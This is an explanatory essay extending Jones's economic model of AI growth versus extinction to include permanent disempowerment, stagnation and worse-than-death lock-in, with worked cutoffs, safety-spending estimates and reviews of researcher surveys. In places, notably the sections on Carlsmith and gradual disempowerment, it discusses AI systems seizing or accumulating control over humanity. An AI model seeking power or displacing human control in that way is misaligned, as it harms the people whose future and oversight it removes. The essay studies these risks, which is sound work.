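# Adding disempowerment and bad lock-in to models of AI growth versus extinction

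## How a growth-versus-extinction model sets an acceptable risk

Some economists model the adoption of advanced AI as a gamble in which either the economy grows much faster and people end up far richer, or everyone dies. Given assumptions about how much people value extra consumption and being alive, such a model yields an acceptable risk, or cutoff, which is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still at least as good as doing without it.

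However, many of the failures that worry researchers would leave people alive. Extending the model means assigning those failures their own values and working out how far the cutoff moves, and in which direction.

Extinction means that no living humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish it from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses its influence over the long-run course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. Under their definition, disempowered people may still be prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that disempowerment could happen in small steps, without a sudden takeover, as states and economies come to depend less on human labour and thinking and people lose the leverage that this dependence gave them.

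Other bad outcomes concern how well people live, whoever is in charge. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but living standards never rise much above some fixed level. Irreversible collapse of civilisation, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as a separate endpoint, could be a severe case of stagnation. A negative-welfare outcome is a future in which lives are on balance worse than not existing. All of these are far worse under lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard or impossible to leave.

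### The choice in Jones's model

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, sets out two models of how to weigh growth from AI against the risk of extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In the first model, society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI, and each year carries the same risk. A widely repeated result from this model is that, with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people whose utility rises with the logarithm of consumption would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of ending human existence.

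The second model is a better base for adding outcomes because it has only one decision and one random event. Society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. If it adopts AI, there is a one-time probability δ that every human dies immediately. If humanity survives, consumption per person then grows at 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI. Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls this the Oppenheimer Question. The model gives a threshold for acceptable risk, but an estimate of the actual risk has to come from elsewhere.

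Jones gives the decision to a social planner, an imaginary official who adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and later. The planner compares the two options by expected utility, which is the sum of the welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. The planner therefore needs to know how good a year of life is at any given level of consumption, and how much a distant year counts relative to a near one.

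### Flow utility and its ceiling

For the welfare that a person gets per year of life, called flow utility, Jones uses a standard form from macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and γ, the risk-aversion coefficient, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Economists call this form "constant relative risk aversion" because someone with these preferences feels the same about a gamble over, say, a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. At γ = 1 the second term becomes log c.

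When γ is above 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption, so without the constant ū every life would be worse than death, which Jones values at zero. At γ = 2 the function is ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero and flow utility rises towards ū. A year of life can therefore be worth at most ū, even to someone with infinite consumption. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility.

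Jones estimates the ceiling from evidence on what people pay for safety. The value of a statistical life is the total amount a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. A typical American figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in Jones's calculation is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In the model this ratio is u(c) divided by u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 2, u′(1) is 1 and u(1) is ū − 1, so a ratio of 6 gives ū = 7.

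An average American today therefore already has six-sevenths of the highest flow utility that consumption can bring. Most of the model's results follow from that fraction.

The ratio of six holds up fairly well on newer data. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $14.2 million in its current table for 2025, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* puts consumption per person that year at $61,285. Over the same 40 remaining years, a year of life is worth about 5.8 years of consumption. Other defensible inputs give a lower ratio. Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), keeps the $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000, which gives about 4.5. At γ = 2, that would raise the final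 cutoff from just under 5% to a little over 6%, so the calibration affects the result but does not determine it.

### From yearly welfare to a cutoff

The planner also discounts future welfare, counting it for less the later it comes. The effective discount rate r is the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight, and in Jones's model r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the planner's pure preference for the present, b is the birth rate and m is the mortality rate. Births lower r because they add people whose welfare counts, and deaths raise it because they remove such people. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so r is 2%. At that rate, a year of welfare 50 years from now has about 37% of the weight of a year now, and one unit of flow utility every year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units today.

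Adding up discounted flow utility while consumption grows at a constant rate g gives total welfare W. With the starting population and today's consumption both set to 1, the sum has a short form:

W = ū/r − 1 / [(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)]

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling from today. The second is the shortfall from living below it while consumption catches up, and faster growth makes the shortfall smaller. For γ = 2:

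- Without AI, g is 2% and W0 = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI that goes well, g is 10% and WA = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.

Adopting AI yields WA with probability 1 − δ and zero with probability δ. It is at least as good as not adopting when (1 − δ)·WA ≥ W0, and the two sides are equal at

δ* = 1 − W0/WA = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

The planner accepts any extinction risk below 4.9% and refuses any above it.

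Simple arithmetic gives the same result as the formula. Success adds 16.7 units of welfare to the 325 that people would have had anyway, for a total of 341.7. Each percentage point of extinction risk reduces expected welfare by 1% of that total, or about 3.4 units. The gain therefore offsets just under five percentage points of risk.

A fivefold increase in the growth rate adds only 16.7 units to a base of 325 because people without AI also get richer and approach the same ceiling, only later. Consumption reaches 7.4 times today's level after 20 years at 10% growth and after 100 years at 2% growth. Flow utility at that point is about 6.9 in either case, and further growth can't raise it by much more than a tenth of a unit. In this model, AI mostly brings forward a standard of living that people would have reached anyway, whereas extinction eliminates all future utility, including what people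 would have had without AI.

### How the cutoff moves

Jones repeats the calculation for three values of γ, for growth of 10% and for an immediate "singularity" with infinite consumption, and with and without a halving of the mortality rate.

| γ | Ceiling ū | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
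| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The cutoff in the third column falls from 35% to 1.9%. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is so far above today's flow utility of 6 that growth can keep adding welfare for a very long time. At γ = 3, the ceiling is half a unit above today's level.

Infinite consumption makes little difference once γ is 2 or more. It removes the shortfall and raises WA from 341.7 to 350, which moves the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%. In an interview with Stanford's business school, which SIEPR republished as *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". But with γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and counts it in favour of values above 1.

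The choice of γ thus matters more than anything else about consumption in the model, but the evidence for its value is indirect, since estimates come largely from how individuals handle risks to their own money. Growiec and Prettner (2025), who use the same utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that applying such an estimate to humanity's survival assumes that a representative individual's preferences also determine how much existential risk humanity should accept. This assumption may be reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

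Less obviously, a planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk. When the discount rate r falls from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as r does. A patient planner has more to lose from extinction and little to gain from reaching the utility ceiling early, because ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it.

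Longer lives reverse most of this caution. If AI halves yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years and the effective discount rate with AI falls to 1.5%. Life at the utility ceiling is then worth 7/0.015, or 466.7, up from 350. With 10% growth, WA falls 8.7 short of that, at 458.0, and the cutoff is 29.0%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra years, since halving mortality with growth still at 2% would give a cutoff of 25.8%. Extra consumption adds little once utility is near its ceiling, but an extra year of life adds another six or seven units of flow utility however rich people already are. Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both affect how many years people live.

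A planner who puts more weight on the future now accepts a higher extinction risk. With the lower discounting described above, halved mortality and infinite consumption, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 91%. It is this high partly because the model fixes the birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones checks this with a second example that has a constant number of births and a fixed lifespan. In that example, doubling the lifespan still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50% if the planner does not discount. He also concedes that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would set lower cutoffs.

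The model shows which assumptions change the acceptable risk and by how much, but these percentages are not recommendations. Jones says in the same interview that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive, and *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden's summary for non-economists, cautions that a model this simple is hard to apply to real decisions about AI.

### Death at zero

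The analysis so far has made one harmless assumption, that extinction has a utility of zero, and one that isn't harmless, that extinction is the only thing that can go wrong.

Jones correctly calls the zero "a free normalization". Adding 100 units to the welfare of every outcome, including extinction, raises both sides of the planner's comparison by 100 and leaves the cutoff at 4.9%. The cutoff does depend on the difference in welfare between being dead and living as people do today. The calibration of six years of consumption sets that difference, though whether it sets it correctly is open to dispute.

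The model treats every failure of AI as extinction, which is a substantive claim about the world. Jones's introduction mentions a risk that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but the equations include only annihilation. The model has no natural way to represent being left behind. Flow utility depends only on consumption, so a population that had lost all say over its future while its consumption grew by 10% a year would count as a complete success, worth 341.7. The only other value available for AI that has gone wrong is zero, which would equate comfortable survivors with the dead.

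Neither value is obviously right. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but allows that it would be much less bad if the AI systems in control created a good future. A reader who accepts this argument might assign disempowerment a value well above zero and well below 341.7. Futures full of suffering would need a value below zero for anyone worried about them, and the model can't represent that either. To include such outcomes, a modeller has to give each one a probability and a value on the scale in Jones's calibration, where death is 0, life at today's living standard for ever is 300, and the future without AI is 325.

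## Putting several bad outcomes into the formula

Suppose AI can go wrong in several ways, and the planner has assigned a probability and a welfare value to each. These affect the decision only through two numbers: p, the total probability of a bad outcome, and B, the average welfare of the bad outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is because a planner who maximises expected utility is indifferent between a failure that is certain to be worth 70 and a lottery over better and worse failures that averages 70.

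### The general cutoff

Adopting AI yields WA with probability 1 − p and B, on average, with probability p. Adoption is at least as good as doing without AI when

(1 − p)·WA + p·B ≥ W0.

Collecting the terms in p turns this into WA − p·(WA − B) ≥ W0, and therefore p·(WA − B) ≤ WA − W0. If failure is worse than success, WA − B is positive, and dividing by it gives the highest acceptable probability of a bad outcome:

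p* = (WA − W0) / (WA − B).

The numerator is the gain from success, 16.7 units in Jones's calibration with γ = 2 and 10% growth. The denominator is the gap between success and failure. Dividing both by WA shows how the result relates to the extinction-only cutoff:

p* = δ* / (1 − B/WA).

When B is zero, the acceptable risk is δ* again, or 4.9%. A positive B makes the denominator less than 1 and raises the acceptable risk, while a negative B lowers it. The acceptable risk is 16.7/191.7, or 8.7%, if the average failure is worth 150, and 16.7/491.7, or 3.4%, if it is worth −150. Jones does not calculate these cases, which combine his calibration with values of B chosen only for illustration.

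Raising B changes the cutoff more than lowering it by the same amount. Raising B from zero to 150 adds 3.8 percentage points to the cutoff, while lowering it to −150 removes 1.5. The cutoff doubles when B is half of WA, about 171, and halves when B is −341.7, as far below zero as success is above it. The cutoff stays above zero for any finite B, because a small enough probability of even a terrible future is worth accepting for a gain of 16.7 units. A higher γ lowers the cutoff at B = 0 without changing this pattern much. At γ = 3, an average failure worth 150 raises the cutoff from 1.9% to 3.5%.

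The formula is most sensitive when B is close to W0. If failure means that people live at today's standard forever, B is 300 and the acceptable risk is 40%. The acceptable risk rises to 77% when B is 320 and to 100% when B is 325. From that point, there is no limit on acceptable risk, because even certain failure would be at least as good as not adopting AI. A modeller who assumes that survivors of a failed transition would live about as well as people do now has therefore almost determined the answer before estimating any probability.

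### A mixture of three outcomes

Consider a set of failures in which half the bad cases are extinction, worth 0. Another 40% are a poor but tolerable future worth 250, somewhat less than today's living standard continued for ever. The last 10% are a terrible future worth −300. The average is

B = 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 250 + 0.1 × (−300) = 70,

and the acceptable risk is 16.7/271.7, or 6.1%.

At this cutoff, the planner accepts a 3.1% chance of extinction, a 2.5% chance of the poor future and a 0.6% chance of the terrible one. The planner therefore tolerates a higher total probability of failure than in the extinction-only model, but a lower probability of extinction, because the possible losses from the other two failures offset part of the 16.7 units that success would add.

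The result depends heavily on how common the terrible future is. If it makes up a tenth of the bad cases, it cancels 30 of the 100 units that the poor future contributes to the average. If it made up a third, with extinction's share reduced to make room, B would be zero and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. That would justify as much caution as certain extinction does, even though most people would survive this set of failures.

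### Lumping and omission

Forcing failures that people survive into an extinction-only model produces one of two errors, lumping or omission.

Lumping means counting every failure as extinction. The modeller values every bad outcome at zero, adds up their probabilities and compares the total with δ* when it should be compared with p*. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* defines AI doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", but its calculation of the tolerable probability of misalignment gives every misaligned takeover a value of zero.

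Lumping makes the planner too cautious if survivors' lives are, on average, worth living. With the mixture above, a planner facing a 5.5% total risk would refuse AI under the lumped cutoff of 4.9%, even though the correct cutoff is 6.1%. If the average failure is worse than death, lumping makes the planner not cautious enough. When B is −150, the planner would accept a 4% risk, even though the correct cutoff is 3.4%.

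Omission means entering only the probability of extinction, so that every other future, including the bad ones, receives the full value WA. This is easy to do by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki put gradual permanent disempowerment on a separate probability branch from AI-driven catastrophe. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe therefore excludes disempowerment, and anyone who uses that estimate in Jones's model unintentionally gives disempowerment the full value WA. A paper can also make both errors. *The Economics of p(doom)* lumps disempowerment with extinction and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this omission when they describe the total risk as greater than their analysis covers.

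To correct for omission, let e be the probability of extinction and d the probability of another failure worth W_D. Success then has probability 1 − e − d, and the planner adopts AI if

(1 − e − d)·WA + d·W_D ≥ W0.

Extinction contributes nothing to the left-hand side because its value is zero. Dividing by WA and solving for e gives the acceptable extinction risk:

e* = δ* − d·(1 − W_D/WA).

The term in brackets gives the number of percentage points by which the acceptable extinction risk falls for each percentage point of probability of the other failure. It is 0.27 for the poor future worth 250 and 1.88 for the terrible future worth −300. Starting from an acceptable extinction risk of 4.9%, a 10% chance of the poor future therefore lowers it to 2.2%, while a 1% chance of the terrible future lowers it to 3.0%. With both at those probabilities, the acceptable extinction risk would be only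 0.3%.

As long as W_D is below WA, the exchange rate is positive, and omitting the failure understates how cautious the planner should be. This is true even of failures much better than extinction, which makes omission a more dangerous error than lumping. A modeller may leave out a mild failure because it seems unimportant beside extinction, but a mild failure can use up the whole allowance if it is likely enough. The poor future does so at a probability of 18.2%.

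Lumping all bad outcomes together as extinction and omitting all but extinction can lead to opposite errors for the same set of risks. In the three-outcome mixture, a total failure probability of 8% includes a 4% probability of extinction. A modeller who looked only at extinction would wrongly adopt AI because 4% is below 4.9%, although the 8% total is above the correct limit of 6.1%. At a total of 5.5%, as above, a modeller who lumped the outcomes together would wrongly refuse because 5.5% is above 4.9%, although it is below 6.1%.

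The wording of a forecast alone can determine which error a reader makes. Sienicki and Sienicki use "existential AI risk" for all AI-mediated outcomes that permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's potential, and "AI extinction risk" for biological extinction alone. A reader who compares Jones's 4.9% with an estimate of existential risk in this broad sense is lumping, while one who compares it with an estimate of extinction risk is making the omission error.

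Omitting these failures causes a larger error when the benefit of AI is smaller, because they then offset a larger share of it. When AI also halves mortality (WA = 458.0, δ* = 29.0%) and the values of the failures stay the same, a 10% chance of the poor future lowers the acceptable extinction risk only to 24.5%, and a 1% chance of the terrible one lowers it only to 27.4%.

### What safety work is worth

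The adoption rule treats the risk as fixed. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lists investment in safety among the factors he leaves out, and notes that it might be best to delay AI until further safety work can no longer reduce the risk. The gap between success and failure also determines how much that work is worth.

With AI adopted, expected welfare is WA − p·(WA − B). Reducing p by one percentage point adds 1% of WA − B, or 3.4 units if every failure is extinction. At γ = 2, with today's consumption as the unit, one unit of welfare is worth about one year of one person's consumption, at least for small payments. W0 no longer appears because the choice is now between safer and less safe AI, with no option to go without it.

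Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the danger from AI, given that it will develop AI anyway. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. A more direct calculation values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

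What that willingness to pay implies for a budget depends on how much risk the money can remove. In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x during a period of danger. At the end of it, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to enjoy a remaining lifetime utility of V. The best level of spending satisfies

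u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V,

where β discounts welfare after the period of danger. On the left is the welfare lost by consuming one unit less. On the right is the reduction in risk that this unit buys, multiplied by the discounted value of surviving. Jones gives the bad state a value of zero. If it has value B instead, V − B replaces V, for the same reason that WA − B appears in the adoption rule.

The baseline has an initial extinction risk of 1%, realised after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that portion, lowering the total to 0.75%. The person values their remaining life at 180 times annual consumption, before adjusting for the ten years that pass, and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

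Two of Jones's sensitivity checks also apply when failure is not worth zero. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP when he halves the value of life, V, and rises to 20.2% when he raises it by half. Because the condition depends only on V − B, halving V is equivalent to setting the value of failure, B, to V/2. Raising V by half is equivalent to setting B to −V/2, which is worse than death, since death is worth zero.

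The same substitution works for the outcomes in the mixture. The table assumes that each failure leaves a person with the same fraction of the value of success as in the adoption model. The extinction-only results, 4.9% and 15.8%, are Jones's, and the table's other percentages are illustrations.

| What failure means | B | Acceptable risk p* | Welfare gained per percentage point of risk removed | Yearly safety spending, share of GDP |
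|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the poor but tolerable future | 250 | 18.2% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| The three-outcome mixture | 70 | 6.1% | 2.7 | 13.4% |
| Always extinction | 0 | 4.9% | 3.4 | 15.8% |
| Always the terrible future | −300 | 2.6% | 6.4 | 22.5% |

If failure means the terrible future instead of extinction, the gain from each point of risk removed nearly doubles, but optimal spending rises by less than half. This is because each additional dollar removes less risk than the last and reduces welfare more as consumption shrinks. Optimal spending falls quickly if failure is less bad than extinction. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would be zero if survivors of a failure kept more than about three-quarters of the value of success.

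Nobody knows the initial risk or how well safety spending works, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The initial risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the share that spending can eliminate from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The effectiveness of spending and the length of the dangerous period vary too. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, lowering the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces optimal spending to zero.

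These frequencies describe the ranges Jones chose, so they do not mean there is a 65% chance that spending 1% of GDP would be right. Widening the range for the initial risk to 0–10% raises the mean to 20.7%. Keeping that range at 0–2% but giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises it to 18.4%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In his August 2025 slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1%, about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That figure seems easier to defend than the 8.1% mean, since it requires only that the risk is not negligible and safety work has some effect.

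The amount people should spend may differ from the amount they have an incentive to spend. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that extinction risk makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to be around for future benefits. A greater threat can therefore weaken the incentive to invest in avoiding it. Jones's baseline mostly avoids this effect because it includes only one danger, which passes after ten years. Any other extinction risks that remained afterwards would lower the discounted value of surviving, and therefore the optimal budget.

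Safety work can also change which failure occurs without changing the total probability of failure. Replacing extinction with the poor but tolerable future adds 250 units, nearly three-quarters of the gain from replacing it with success, while replacing it with the terrible future loses 300 units. Jones's function δ(x) covers only the probability of extinction, so both changes would look like equal progress by that measure.

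## Separating the outcomes and estimating their probabilities

The formula for p* requires a list of outcomes in which every possible future belongs to exactly one outcome. If two outcomes overlap, the planner counts some futures twice, and any future the list omits receives the value of success by default.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) divides the ways humanity could lose its future into four classes, by how far humanity gets towards technological maturity, the point at which its productive power and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Human extinction comes before that point. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches it, but in a dismal form that nobody can repair. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects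 and later loses them.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) groups extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia under a single criterion, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) uses welfare instead, defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction "or of an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare".

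Applied to six possible futures, the definitions agree on immediate extinction and on little else.

| Future | Bostrom | Ord | Trammell and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies soon after AI arrives | Human extinction | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Civilisation collapses for good | Permanent stagnation | Catastrophe | Catastrophe only if almost no welfare remains |
| Living standards level off near today's | Permanent stagnation | Catastrophe | Survival |
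| People live well but have lost control for good | Flawed realisation, in most versions | Catastrophe, in most versions | Survival |
| Lives are worse than not existing | Flawed realisation | Catastrophe | Unclear, since the loss is more than complete |
| A prosperous century with mature technology, then extinction | Subsequent ruination | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, a century later |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's definition of catastrophe is the easiest to use in a welfare calculation, because every future that meets it is worth about zero and a single probability can cover them all. But a poor future worth 250 doesn't meet it. In a model with only catastrophe and survival, that future counts as a success, which is the omission error.

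Bostrom's classes group together outcomes with very different levels of welfare. A flawed realisation might leave people comfortable but powerless, or permanently miserable. The value of an outcome also depends on when extinction happens. On Jones's scale, a successful transition is worth 213 if extinction follows after 50 years and 294 if it follows after 100, because the planner discounts the lost years at 2%. If extinction a century away were the only possible failure, the acceptable risk would be 35% instead of 4.9%.

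Ord's criterion can be stricter or more lenient than that of Jones's planner. If living standards stay at today's level forever, humanity loses most of its potential by Ord's criterion, but the planner still values the future at 300. If a disaster kills most people and humanity then fully recovers, that potential remains intact, but the planner counts every death.

### A list without overlaps

A modeller can avoid overlaps by classifying whole futures, from the adoption of AI onwards. The first question is whether everyone dies within a fixed period, such as ten years. If not, the modeller asks whether the future is worth less than zero, between zero and the 325 that people would have had without AI, or at least 325, and whether humans keep control. Extinction after the fixed period lowers a future's value but doesn't move it into the extinction category.

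These questions produce seven categories: early extinction, and each of three levels of welfare with and without human control. Control has no value of its own in Jones's model, but it needs a separate question because many forecasters estimate the chance that humans lose control, and the modeller has to work out what that estimate implies for welfare.

Modellers need to decide in advance how to classify some borderline cases. For example, if a few people use AI to rule everyone else permanently, some humans are in control but most aren't. Classifying this future as either disempowerment or bad lock-in is defensible, as long as the modeller doesn't count it under both.

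Each added category needs its own probability, so the model shouldn't include unnecessary ones. Only the average welfare of the bad outcomes affects the cutoff, so splitting a category changes nothing if the modeller already knows its average. Splitting helps when the average is a guess about an unknown mix of outcomes. It is reasonable to split a category when its members differ enough in welfare to move the cutoff past the estimated risk.

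Suppose half of the bad cases are extinction and half are futures in which people survive without control, worth anywhere from 100 to 300. B then lies between 50 and 150, and the acceptable risk between 5.7% and 8.7%. Anywhere in that range, a planner who estimates the total risk at 3% adopts AI and one who estimates it at 15% refuses. At 7%, the decision depends on how well the survivors live, so the survival futures need to be split into separate outcomes. Extinction by an engineered virus and extinction by starvation can be counted as one outcome, although someone choosing which safety work to fund would want to separate them.

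### Disempowerment as a stage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People are paid because their work is useful, and firms make what people want in order to earn that money.

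AI could break this link through ordinary incentives, even if no AI system seeks power. Firms that hand decisions to faster and cheaper AI outcompete firms that keep humans in charge. People who expect AI to take over a job invest less in learning it, which makes the replacement more likely. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, consumers have less influence over what firms produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies can use their new wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of further automation.

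Kulveit and colleagues divide the economic result into relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. On Jones's scale, relative disempowerment could be worth 300 or more and absolute disempowerment close to zero or less, so a modeller needs a separate category for each.

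They also argue that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need substantial resources and might no longer be able to secure them. The categories are then stages as well as alternatives. If people live at a constant flow utility u and face a yearly extinction risk h, their future is worth

u / (r + h).

At today's flow utility of 6, disempowerment without further danger is worth 6/0.02, or 300. A yearly extinction risk of 1% lowers that to 6/0.03, or 200. If disempowerment were the only way for AI to go wrong, this drop in value would lower the acceptable risk from 40% to 11.8%. The value of 200 already includes the risk of later extinction, so that risk shouldn't also be counted in the probability of extinction.

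The case for this last step is weaker than the case for a loss of influence. A state has a clear reason to listen less to people it doesn't need. For extinction to follow, AI-run firms or states would also have to take what people already own or price them out of what they need, and people would have to fail to stop this with whatever power they had left. That could happen, but the argument doesn't give a value for h.

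Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also treat lost economic power as a possible step towards extinction. They list the economic displacement of humans among "hazardous social conditions", along with unsafe development races and human enfeeblement, and put the deployment of dangerous AI systems in a separate tier. They focus on extinction because it is relatively concrete and people broadly agree that it matters. Those are good reasons for choosing a research target, but a welfare calculation still has to include displaced people who survive.

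In the simplest of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, a society stuck at one level of technology faces the same positive risk every year, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Stagnation in that model is therefore also a stage, and the formula above applies to it.

### The AI Impacts question

The most widely quoted probabilities come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. In the main question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, respondents estimate the chance that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

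AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean answer was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

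Each answer is the probability that either outcome happens, so it sets an upper limit on the respondent's probability of extinction, which could be far lower. People often drop this distinction when they repeat the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

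The word "similarly" makes the answers harder to interpret. Respondents who took it strictly would count only disempowerment about as bad as extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart seem to read it this way when they report that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". On this reading, every bad case is worth about zero, and the planner can compare the 10% with the cutoff of 4.9%. Other respondents may have counted any permanent loss of control, including cases where people survive in comfort.

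The decision can depend on extinction's share of the bad cases. Suppose the survivors live in the poor but tolerable future worth 250. A total risk of 10% is then just acceptable if extinction makes up 30% of the bad cases, and the planner should refuse AI if the share is larger. The mean answer, 18.2%, is roughly the highest total risk the planner would accept if none of the bad cases were extinction, so at that level almost any share of extinction would be reason to refuse.

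When dividing probability among several categories, a modeller should generally use the means of people's answers rather than the medians, even though a few extreme answers can shift the means. Each person's probabilities for a complete list of outcomes add up to 100%, so the means do too, but the medians may not.

The answers are also too sensitive to wording to support fine distinctions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question was 5%. The median was 10% for a narrower question, about human inability to control AI systems causing the same outcomes. The narrower event is part of the general one, so it can't be more likely, although different people answered the two questions.

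Newer surveys still combine extinction and loss of control in one question. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the risk of extinction by 2050 or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it was low or impossible to estimate.

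Estimates for extinction alone usually come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with current and former AI company staff. In them, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. These estimates fit δ in Jones's model. But Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so its interviews are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

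### Forecasts that count deaths

Forecasters prefer verifiable outcomes, and deaths are easier to verify than disempowerment. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

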